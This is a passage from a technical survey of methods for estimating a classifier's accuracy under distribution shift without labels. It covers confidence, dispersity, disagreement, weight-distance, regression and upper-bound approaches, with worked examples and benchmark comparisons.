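| DoC | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Calibration on the source only | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so PAPE's lead over calibration on the source alone would be only 0.1 points of accuracy. ATC did barely better than assuming no change, although it did better on photographs, so success on one type of data is weak evidence of success on another. Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, which develops software for monitoring deployed models, and two of them also worked on the study by Kivimäki and colleagues. Their test covers only tables of personal data, and the first step would need a different classifier for images.

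### How the answers spread over the classes

In new conditions, a model may assign almost all inputs to a few classes and still be confident in every answer. If the pedestrian model classified nearly every foggy patch as empty with high confidence, all the estimators above would estimate a high accuracy. The distribution of its answers across the classes would still be a warning sign.

Confidence optimal transport, the method of Lu and colleagues, uses this distribution. It matches each target input to a class so that the classes occur as often as in the source. It scores each match as one minus the probability that the model gives to the matched class, and the lowest possible average score is the estimated error. If every input can be matched to the class the model predicts, the estimate is the same as with average confidence. Suppose half of the source patches contain a pedestrian, but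 the model predicts "empty" for all ten target patches in the example. Five of them have to be matched to "pedestrian", and the average score is lowest when these are the five with the lowest confidences, from .50 to .66. This raises the estimated error from 28.9% to 36.9%. The increase is unwarranted if pedestrians are rarer in the new conditions.

The nuclear norm measures confidence and spread together. Arrange the predicted probabilities in a matrix $P$ with one row for each of $m$ inputs and one column for each of $K$ classes, add up the singular values of $P$, which measure how strongly its rows extend in independent directions, and rescale:

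$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(m,K)\,m}}.$$

With two classes, the result is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses both classes equally often. It is 0.71 if the model is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.5 if it always gives each class a probability of one half. Developers need labelled data from other shifts to convert these results into accuracy percentages.

The size of a gradient is another signal that needs such a conversion. To compute it, one treats the model's own answers as labels and measures how strongly the training loss would change the model's weights. For one image in a two-class model with final features $h$ and confidence $s$, the last layer's gradient has size $\sqrt{2}\,(1-s)\lVert h\rVert$. With the same features, a patch with confidence .58 produces a gradient about ten times as large as one with confidence .96. A large gradient suggests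 that the model fits the new data poorly, but a confident mistake produces a small gradient, just as it raises average confidence.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, from October 2025, compared twelve measures of confidence, spread (which it calls dispersity), or both. One experiment tested a fixed model on many corrupted test sets of small photographs, birds and ImageNet objects, and assessed how well a straight line related each measure to true accuracy. The other ranked many models on one test set. The table gives the averages.

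| Measure | Uses | $R^2$ with accuracy, over test sets | Rank correlation, over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | confidence | 0.863 | 0.656 |
| DoC | confidence | 0.865 | 0.746 |
| ATC | confidence | 0.891 | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | spread | 0.914 | 0.529 |
| Confidence optimal transport | both | 0.971 | 0.848 |
| Nuclear norm | both | 0.984 | 0.883 |

The nuclear norm was also the most consistent. Its $R^2$ was at least 0.96 for every network, whereas ATC's ranged from 0.41 to 0.99. In ranking models on tissue slides from a new hospital, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC.

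These figures measure correlation, not estimation error. A measure with an $R^2$ of 1 can still give estimates 20 points off until someone fits the line with labelled data. ATC, DoC and average confidence give a percentage without that step, so the table understates their practical advantage.

Measures that use spread also depend on class balance. When the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, the nuclear norm and optimal transport became less reliable, while average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy. On the ring road, where 5% of patches contain a pedestrian, this ratio is about 0.05. Even a model that classified every patch correctly and with certainty would have a nuclear norm of only 0.85 there.

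### A test on chest X-rays

Medicine provides a test in which errors matter and the classes are unbalanced, so accuracy alone is not enough. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every sick patient. Clinicians also need the recall, which is the share of sick patients the model identifies, and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of its negative predictions that are correct.

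Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended ATC and DoC to these measures in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. Their version of ATC sets one confidence threshold for the images the model flags and another for the images it clears. It chooses them so that, on the validation set, the share of flagged images above their threshold matches the PPV and the share of cleared images above theirs matches the NPV. On new images, these shares estimate the PPV and NPV, and the other measures are calculated from the resulting counts. Suppose the model flags 300 of 1,000 X-rays, with an estimated PPV of 80% and an estimated NPV of 95%. The estimated counts are then 240 true alarms, 60 false alarms, 665 correct all-clears and 35 missed cases, so the estimated recall is 240/275 = 87% and the estimated accuracy is 90.5%.

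Each model was trained to detect one of three conditions: fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The training images came from one of three public collections, with about 223,000, 161,000 and 112,000 X-rays, and each model was tested on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two. The estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the model's own collection and 5 points (standard deviation 2) on the others. If a hospital would withdraw a model whose accuracy had dropped by 5 points, it could not rely on an estimator with errors of that size to decide when to do so.

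The extended version of ATC did best overall across the seven measures. Average confidence estimated accuracy about as well, but it estimated PPV and the F1 score very poorly. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. In preliminary tests, neither temperature scaling nor a version with a separate temperature for each class brought a clear improvement.

They then simulated two shifts in the task of detecting pleural effusion, so that they knew what had changed. For the first, they added two vertical white bars to the sides of some X-rays. In training, the presence or absence of the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of cases, and the model learned to use them as a shortcut. They varied this share from 0% to 100% across test sets of 1,000 images, keeping the disease equally common in all of them. The estimates fell when the true performance fell, but every method still overestimated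 performance when the bars were misleading more often than in training. When the bars were misleading less often, the methods underestimated it. The model was badly calibrated on the images that had become more common.

The second simulation varied only how common the disease was, from 5% to 95% of patients, compared with 38% in the original data. All the methods had trouble, although the X-rays of sick and healthy patients looked the same as before. Their estimates were close to the true values at 38% and became less accurate as the disease became rarer or more common. The original forms of ATC and DoC estimated recall and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model clears) well, since these do not depend on how common the disease is, but they could not track the changes in PPV. The extended versions estimated PPV better, though still with large errors, and estimated recall and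 specificity less well.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how PPV goes wrong. Suppose a model finds 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. When 38% of patients are sick, its PPV is 85%. When 5% are sick, most of its alarms are false, and its PPV is 32%. Suppose also that 92% of the true alarms and 44% of the false ones are above ATC's threshold for flagged images, which makes the estimate right at 38%. At 5%, the estimate is

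$$0.32 \times 92\% + 0.68 \times 44\% \approx 60\%,$$

almost twice the true value. A clinic that moved the model from a specialist ward to general screening could expect a shift of this kind. The class reweighting of Lipton and colleagues would correct it if prevalence were really the only change, and Flühmann and colleagues recommend running methods that detect and identify shifts alongside the estimators. Such methods still have to assume which shifts are possible.

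### Choosing among chest X-ray models

A hospital may only need to know which of several available models would work best on its patients. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranks six public models for detecting pneumonia on 88,018 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection that none of the models had seen in training. Labels came from one of three other collections, which had 37,457, 4,770 and 563 X-rays.

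Their method goes a step beyond reading off the model's confidence:

1. Sort the target images by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into bins.
2. Pretend that every image in a bin is healthy, add as many labelled source images with pneumonia, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. Test it on held-out source images.
3. Do the same again, pretending that every image in the bin shows pneumonia and adding healthy source images.
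4. Take the difference between the two test results. It is large if the bin contains mostly one class, since only one of the two pretences is then nearly true, and close to zero if the bin is mixed.

A good model separates sick patients from healthy ones, so its bins should give large differences. A model's score averages these differences, starting with the bins where the model is most certain and adding the others step by step.

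The reference ranking ordered the models by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. When the researchers fitted a small classification layer on the source labels, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.943 for all three sources. With six models, this means that one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order.

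Ranking the models by their AUC on held-out source data did nearly as well. This baseline reached a correlation of 1.000 with the largest source, 0.829 with the middle one and 0.943 with the smallest. When no layer was fitted, the baseline beat the label-free score for two of the three sources. The label-free score had its clearest advantage when there were few source labels for testing. With 50 held-out images from the largest source, its average correlation was 0.683, against 0.605 for the baseline. With 50 from the smallest, it was 0.880 against 0.706.

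Larrea and colleagues tested six models, which is few for a correlation, on one disease and one target collection. As an experimental control, they selected target images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source. They state that the method does not require this selection, but the selection needs target labels and removes the change in prevalence that caused the largest problems for Flühmann and colleagues. The method only ranks models, so it does not estimate the error rate of the model it ranks first.

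## Estimating error from disagreement, retraining and past shifts

Confidence methods use the outputs of one trained model. Other estimators need more computation or more data. Some train additional models and compare them with the first, and others use labelled data from earlier shifts to learn how shifts affect accuracy.

### Disagreement between two training runs

A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are usually random, so two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the share of unlabelled images on which two such models disagree is close to the error of either one. They trained networks with different initial weights on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had an average error of 33.7%, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%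 of the test images. When the two networks in a pair also had separate training data, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement was 34.8%.

Nothing in the definitions makes these two numbers equal. Suppose two pedestrian models each have an error of $\varepsilon$, and both are wrong on a share $c$ of the patches. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so their disagreement is

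$$D = 2(\varepsilon - c).$$

If two models each have error $\varepsilon$, their disagreement rate is 0 if they make the same mistakes and $2\varepsilon$ if they have no mistakes in common. It equals $\varepsilon$ only if they share half of their mistakes. For example, suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 foggy patches. If they share 50 of those mistakes, they disagree on 100 patches, and using the disagreement rate as the error estimate gives the correct value of 10%. If they share 90, they disagree on only 20 patches, and the estimate is 2%.

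Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated on the target. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of runs that predict it. For two classes the proof is short:

1. Take all patches for which a share $q$ of the runs answers "pedestrian".
2. Two random runs disagree on such a patch with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
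3. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these patches contains a pedestrian. A random run misses those with probability $1-q$ and raises a false alarm on the rest with probability $q$, so its error is also $2q(1-q)$.
4. The same holds for every $q$, so disagreement equals error over all patches.

For $q = 0.8$, the error and the disagreement are both 32%. Suppose that in fog only half of these patches contain a pedestrian. The error is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%, but the disagreement is still 32%. The worst case is when every run makes the same mistake. If 5% of the foggy patches show people that every run classifies as bollards, these patches add 5 percentage points to the error but nothing to the disagreement.

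Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, simplify the proof and argue that using the result in this way is circular. They show that expected disagreement is the ensemble's own prediction of its error, the average of $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ over the inputs. Disagreement is therefore closely related to average confidence and, like it, depends on calibration in the target. Checking that calibration requires target labels, which developers could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in a caveat they added after reading a preprint of the note.

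Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. Calibration was worse on the shifted data, and it worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration argument doesn't explain.

Jiang and colleagues report that disagreement roughly matched error for pretrained networks on most shifts between the four styles of PACS. The exceptions were the shifts from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, estimates from plain disagreement were off by 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points on average, depending on the shift.

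### Agreement on the line

The method of Baek and colleagues does not require disagreement to equal error. It uses a pattern they observed in hundreds of neural networks. Where the networks' accuracies lie on a line (accuracy on the line), the agreement between pairs of networks does too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Since agreement needs no labels, developers can fit its line and use it for accuracy:

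1. Train or collect several networks for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure the agreement on the source validation images and on the unlabelled target images.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit $\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S) + b$.
4. Insert a network's source accuracy in place of the source agreement. The result is its estimated target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239 on the probit scale. A source accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on that scale, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which converts back to 88.3%. The line fitted to true accuracy gives 87.4%, so the estimate is 0.9 points too high.

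A refined version also uses the target agreement of the particular network. Write $z_S(h)$ and $z_T(h)$ for the probit values of network $h$'s source and target accuracy. If all the points lie on the same line, then for any pair $h$ and $h'$

$$\frac{z_T(h)+z_T(h')}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T) + a\left(\frac{z_S(h)+z_S(h')}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S)\right).$$

Only the two target accuracies on the left are unknown. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and three networks are enough for a unique solution. If a network agrees with the others less than the line predicts, its estimated accuracy is lower.

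The table gives the mean absolute error of this version in percentage points, with ATC and plain disagreement for comparison.

| Target data | $R^2$ of the agreement line | Agreement on the line | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| ImageNet, new test set | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
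| CIFAR-10.2, a new test set | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

Baek and colleagues state that the error is at most 2 points where the line holds. This is true in their results for six of eight such shifts, and the exceptions are the two new test sets in the table.

Unlike ATC, the method lets developers check without labels whether agreement follows a line, and treat the estimate as unreliable if it doesn't. On the tissue slides, where accuracy does not follow a line, agreement fits one badly too, with an $R^2$ of 0.226. The method's estimates for the tissue slides were still better than those of the other methods, but on the wildlife photographs average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.46 points.

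However, a good fit does not guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits almost perfectly but has a slope of 0.839, while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.768. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives a target accuracy of 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. On all six shifts for which Baek and colleagues report well-fitting lines, the agreement line overestimates such a network's accuracy, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. Comparing the slopes would reveal the mismatch, but this requires target labels.

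The check also uses only images, so it cannot detect a new labelling rule for people on scooters. It can also miss errors when networks share a shortcut, because they may continue to agree after the shortcut stops working. Baek and colleagues observed that the two lines match but did not prove when this happens. They found the match only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

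Most of these tests used at least 150 networks per shift. A car maker with only one network could save copies of it at several points during training and compare those. In tests, this method gave average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1, another new test set, and 3.61 on the new ImageNet test set.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted, or fine-tuned, for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually changes the network little, so fine-tuned copies may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the copies differ: random initial weights for the final layer, a different order of the training examples, and a different random subset of the training data.

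The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score, which is accuracy for the pictures and sentence pairs and F1 for the questions. If the true accuracy is 70%, for example, an error of 14.6% is about 10 percentage points.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
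|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The image results come from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with only a new final layer fitted. Copies that differed only in the order or subset of training examples agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so their agreement line was close to the diagonal, where target accuracy would equal source accuracy. The points still lay close to a line, so the check on $R^2$ would pass even though the estimates missed much of the loss in accuracy.

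Developers can also compare fine-tuned versions of different foundation models. On question answering and text classification, language models with different pretraining data followed matching lines for accuracy and agreement. Vision models with different pretraining data may follow different lines, as Miller and colleagues found with wildlife classifiers.

The paper's language tests mainly used GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, which are small by current standards, and mostly covered tasks that need a new final layer. A developer who only sends prompts to a commercial language model cannot restart its final layer.

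### Projection Norm

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, compare the weights of two networks instead of their answers. Their method assumes that the developers built the model by fine-tuning a pretrained network:

1. Run the model on the target images and treat its answers as labels, called pseudo-labels.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained network and fine-tune it on the pseudo-labelled target images.
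3. Fine-tune another fresh copy on the same number of labelled source images.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two copies. A larger distance suggests a higher target error.

A model with two weights illustrates why this can reveal something that the outputs do not. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two features, and the second feature, which might measure haze, is always 0 in training. Given a training image with features (1, 0) and correct output 1, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the weights (1, 0). The model's output for a new image with features (1, 1) is also 1, although the correct output is 2, so a method that uses only outputs would detect no change.

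Retraining from zero on the new image with the pseudo-label 1 spreads the weight over both features and gives (0.5, 0.5). The distance from (1, 0) is 0.71. If the second feature had stayed at 0, the distance would have been zero.

The method can also raise a false alarm. In the same example, if haze did not affect the correct output, the model would be right about the new image, but the distance would still be 0.71. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method responds to all differences between two distributions, including harmless ones, and that it typically overestimates error under label shift.

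They measured how well a straight line fit each method's result against the true error over many shifted test sets. The table gives this fit as $R^2$, averaged over network types. Language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of two networks | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.409 |
| ATC | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.522 |
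| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.603 |

Projection Norm's lead came mostly from the hardest image sets. All the methods did well when the error was below 40%, but average confidence and ATC often underestimated higher errors. Projection Norm still worked at errors around 90%. No method did well on language inference.

Projection Norm gives a distance rather than an error rate, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out, so developers need labelled data from other shifts to convert it. They also need enough target images for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, $R^2$ fell from 0.942 with 1,000 images to 0.903 with 500 and 0.466 with 100.

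Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. They converted each method's result into an error rate using a line fitted to results on ordinary corrupted images. At the largest alterations, the network got every image wrong, but Projection Norm predicted an error of 28.1% and the other methods predicted less than 0%. Projection Norm did detect a problem, but a developer who relied on its estimate would have expected the network to be more than 70% accurate.

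### When several estimates coincide

Similar results from several estimators are less reassuring if the estimators tend to be wrong on the same data. Yu and colleagues tested whether they do, using one type of network on CIFAR-100. For each method, they fitted a line to predict the true error from the method's result, then recorded the residual for each test set, which is the gap between the predicted and true error. They then correlated the residuals of different methods.

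Average confidence had a correlation of 0.98 with both ATC and entropy. When one of these three methods underestimated the error on a test set, the others did too. Disagreement between two networks had correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 with them, although it might seem to be a separate source of evidence. Projection Norm's correlations with the other methods were between −0.19 and 0.05.

If two estimates have equally large errors, with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

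$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.98$ this is 0.995$s$, so averaging ATC with average confidence removes about 0.5% of the error. For $\rho = -0.19$, the value for ATC and Projection Norm, it is 0.64$s$. If the errors of entropy, average confidence and ATC are equally large, the measured correlations imply that the three together are about as informative as 1.03 independent estimates. So if all three estimate the pedestrian model's accuracy in fog at about 90%, this is hardly better evidence than one of them alone.

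The fitted lines had removed each method's average bias. When the methods are used without target labels, a shared tendency to overestimate accuracy would add to these correlated errors.

Combining different kinds of method helped only slightly in this test. Averaging Projection Norm with ATC raised $R^2$ from 0.978 to 0.982. Projection Norm already fitted well, so there was little room to improve.

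### Self-training ensembles

Two models that share a mistake do not reveal it by disagreeing, so Chen and colleagues train extra models to disagree with the first one where it is probably wrong:

1. Train several check models on the source data.
2. Flag every target image for which their majority vote differs from the original model's answer.
3. Use the majority vote as a pseudo-label for each flagged image.
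4. Train the check models again on the source data and, with a small weight, on the pseudo-labelled images. Then repeat from step 2.

The estimated accuracy is the share of images that are not flagged. This works if the check models are right wherever the original model is right, keep disagreeing with it on flagged images, and either are right or disagree with one another on its remaining mistakes. The last condition fails when every check model confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a bollard.

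Chen and colleagues tested two ways to produce the check models. One used different random initial weights, and the other trained the network to give source and target images similar internal features. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, matching the features gave an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 14.9 for random starts. On wildlife photographs, where the class frequencies differed between source and target, random starts did better, with 1.5 points against 3.5. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the best method requires some prior knowledge about the data. Developers without target labels could not calculate these errors to choose between the two versions.

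### Regression on past shifts

Another approach treats each dataset as one training example for a regression. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) take a labelled set that resembles the training data and transform its images in many ways to create new sets. They use the original labels to measure the classifier's accuracy on each of these sets, then fit a regression that predicts accuracy from a vector of the set's statistics, such as the average of its image features. The regression can then estimate the classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset from the same statistics.

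Suppose the developers of the pedestrian model use one statistic, the distance $d$ between the average features of a set of images and those of the clear-city images. They add light, medium and heavy artificial fog and find accuracies of 92%, 87% and 82% at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The fitted line for accuracy, in percent, is $97 - 5d$, so the estimated accuracy on footage from the foggy city, at a distance of 2.6, is 84%.

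The line shows how accuracy falls as artificial fog increases the distance. In the real city, part of the distance may come from differently coloured buildings, which may not affect the model at all, and the accuracy estimate would then be too low. It would be too high if a smeared lens hid many pedestrians but moved the average features only slightly. Labelled footage from more cities would cover more kinds of change, but Chen and colleagues object that collecting it is expensive or even impractical, and that the regression may still fail on distributions unlike those it was fitted to.

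Each new model ordinarily needs its own regression. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, try to avoid this with meta-learning, which here means learning from many earlier models how to evaluate a new one. Their system, MetaEvaluator, works in three stages:

1. Run a pool of reference models on many labelled, shifted datasets. For each model and dataset, record the accuracy and three distances between the model's features on its training data and on the shifted data.
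2. Train one small network to predict accuracy from the three distances and a short list of numbers specific to each model, called a context vector.
3. For a new model, measure its accuracy on some of the labelled datasets and use the results to fit a context vector, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Then compute the distances for the unlabelled target data and predict the accuracy.

The researchers generated 3.4 million examples of database questions and 2.5 million images for this, at an estimated cost of $946. Evaluating a new model then took one to two minutes, compared with about three hours for two methods that retrain the model. The method needs no labels for the target data, but it does need a large labelled collection whose shifts resemble the target's.

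### Comparisons across methods

Pham and colleagues compared MetaEvaluator with estimators from several of these families on image classification and on text-to-SQL, in which a language model translates a question into a database query. A third test used only the text outputs of five language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were current in late 2025. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

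| Method | Text-to-SQL | Images | Text outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.7 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| DoC | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| AGD | 15.0 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| Regression on shifted datasets | 12.0 | 11.8 | – |
| Self-training ensembles | – | 10.1 | – |
| Average over the most similar labelled datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 | – |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

AGD appears to be the disagreement method of Jiang and colleagues. The paper lists an average of 11.3 for self-training ensembles, but the five results it gives for them average 10.1.

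MetaEvaluator's lead is large, but the comparison favours it. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and their method uses the new model's measured accuracy on labelled shifted datasets, whereas ATC and DoC normally use only source labels. The second-last row of the table shows the value of these extra labels. A simple average of the new model's accuracy over the labelled datasets most similar to the target gave a smaller error than every method above it.

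The results for text outputs need particular caution. The commercial models in this test did not supply the class probabilities that ATC and DoC normally use, so the researchers gave all methods distances that a separate language model computed from the texts. MetaEvaluator also compares the target data with a model's training data, which outsiders do not have for commercial models, so the researchers presumably used another dataset instead.

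Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) tested ATC, DoC and another dedicated accuracy estimator, LEAP, against methods adapted from calibration and from the estimation of class frequencies. The dedicated estimators mostly did best under covariate shift and label shift, and DoC did very well under covariate shift. The adapted methods were sometimes very accurate and sometimes badly wrong under label shift.

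The same estimator's accuracy can also vary greatly within one study. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ATC's average error was 2.9 points on one classification test and 35.6 on another. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the larger error to 27.4 points but raised the smaller one to 3.6. A car maker therefore cannot use an estimator's error on a benchmark of other shifts to predict its error in fog.

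## Why estimates are too optimistic under large shifts, and upper bounds as an alternative

Most comparisons score an estimator by its average error over many shifts, so an estimate 5 points too high counts the same as one 5 points too low. In practice, the common estimators usually overestimate accuracy.

### Mostly overestimates

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested four estimators on 11 image datasets. The shifts included artificial corruptions, satellite images from later years, unseen subtypes of each class, and moves from photographs to paintings and sketches. They trained some networks on source data alone and others on unlabelled target images as well. The table covers 90 combinations of shift and network, a number inferred from the reported percentages. It leaves out two training methods, which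 are discussed separately below.

| Estimator | Average error (points) | Cases where it overestimated accuracy | Average size of those overestimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 88% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 83% | 12.2 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 74% | 8.5 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 70% | 8.4 |

An unbiased estimator would overestimate accuracy in roughly half of the cases. ATC has the smallest average error, at 6.7 points, but overestimates account for 5.9 of those points. The gap between estimated and true accuracy also grew as true accuracy fell, so the estimates were least reliable under the largest shifts.

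Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, reran the four estimators and found the same bias, with ATC overestimating accuracy in 71% of cases. They used nearly the same datasets and training methods, so their result confirms the calculation but adds little independent evidence.

Part of the cause is overconfidence, which *MANO* (2024) attributes partly to the way the softmax function handles errors in the logits. With two classes, a difference of 4 between the logits gives a confidence of 98%. If fog halves the difference to 2, the confidence is still 88%, even if accuracy has dropped to 60%. Average confidence also can't fall below 50% with two classes, so it can never estimate an accuracy lower than that.

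### What an average over shifts hides

Suppose an estimator is off by 1 point on each of nine mild shifts and overestimates accuracy by 30 points in dense fog. Its average error of 3.9 points can look acceptable even though the estimate is badly wrong in dense fog, where the developers need it. On the mild shifts, they might have done almost as well using the validation score.

Underestimating a model's error also has different consequences from overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the car maker allows an error of at most 10%. If the estimate is 8% and the true error is 15%, the company puts an unacceptable model on the road. If the estimate is 15% and the true error is 8%, it delays the release or pays for labels it did not need.

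The developers should report a higher error when underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose each point by which the reported error is too low does nine times as much harm as each point by which it is too high. Raising the reported error slightly then reduces the expected harm as long as the chance that the true error is higher exceeds 10%. The developers should therefore report the 90th percentile of the plausible errors. To find that percentile, they need to know how far off the estimator can be in fog.

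### The circularity of validating an estimator

Developers test an estimator on labelled, shifted datasets to see how far off it can be. Applying the result to the foggy city assumes that fog affects the model and the estimator in the same way as the shifts in those datasets. As with calibration, testing this assumption would require labelled foggy images.

Since no method can work for every shift, Rosenfeld and Garg argue that anyone who uses such an estimator implicitly assumes that whatever made it work in past tests will hold again. They note that this is the old philosophical problem of induction. They also object that, for most estimators, nobody can say what has to hold, so nobody can judge whether it holds in fog.

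They also tested how well a safety margin chosen on some datasets works on another. For each estimator, they subtracted a fixed number of points from every accuracy estimate, chosen so that 95% of the estimates on all datasets but one were safe, meaning no higher than the true accuracy. They then applied the same margin to the remaining dataset, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. With ATC, 94.4% of the estimates on the remaining datasets were safe, but the average error rose from 6.7 to 15.0 points, and the unsafe estimates were still too high by 8.8 points on average. When the goal was 99%, 97.8% of ATC's estimates were safe and the average error was 30.9 points.

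Margins therefore transferred fairly well between benchmark datasets, but with a serious drawback. It is unknown whether they would transfer to a kind of shift that no benchmark contains.

### An upper bound from a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg propose computing an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. Write $\varepsilon_T(f,f')$ for the share of target inputs on which two classifiers $f$ and $f'$ give different answers, and $\varepsilon_S(f,f')$ for the same share in the source. Their disagreement discrepancy is the difference,

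$$\Delta(f,f') = \varepsilon_T(f,f') - \varepsilon_S(f,f').$$

Let $y^*$ be the true labelling, which gives every input its correct label. A model's error is its disagreement with $y^*$, so

$$\varepsilon_T(f) = \varepsilon_S(f) + \Delta(f,y^*).$$

This equation holds by definition. The developers can measure $\varepsilon_S(f)$ but not $\Delta(f,y^*)$, which depends on target labels. The method, called DIS², replaces the true labelling with a critic, a second classifier trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible:

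1. Run the model on the source images and on the unlabelled target images, and record its answers.
2. Train a linear classifier on the network's internal features, or on its logits alone. For source images, the critic learns to repeat the model's answer. For target images, it learns to give the opposite answer or, with more than two classes, any other answer.
3. Repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out images.

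The bound needs one assumption: the true labelling produces no larger discrepancy than the critic $f'$, so that $\Delta(f,y^*) \le \Delta(f,f')$. The argument for it is that training chose the critic to contradict the model in the target, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random samples,

$$\varepsilon_T(f) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(f) + \hat\Delta(f,f') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}.$$

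The hats mark values measured on $n_S$ held-out source images and $n_T$ held-out target images. The last term allows for sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values can differ from its expectation. Each source image affects both the measured source error and the measured source disagreement, so its contribution can vary twice as much as that of a target image. Squaring this ratio gives the factor of 4.

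Suppose the pedestrian model errs on 5% of source patches. The critic contradicts it on 2% of source patches and 30% of foggy ones, and the developers have 10,000 independent patches from each city. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the last term is 2.7 points, so the bound is

$$5\% + (30\% - 2\%) + 2.7\% = 35.7\%.$$

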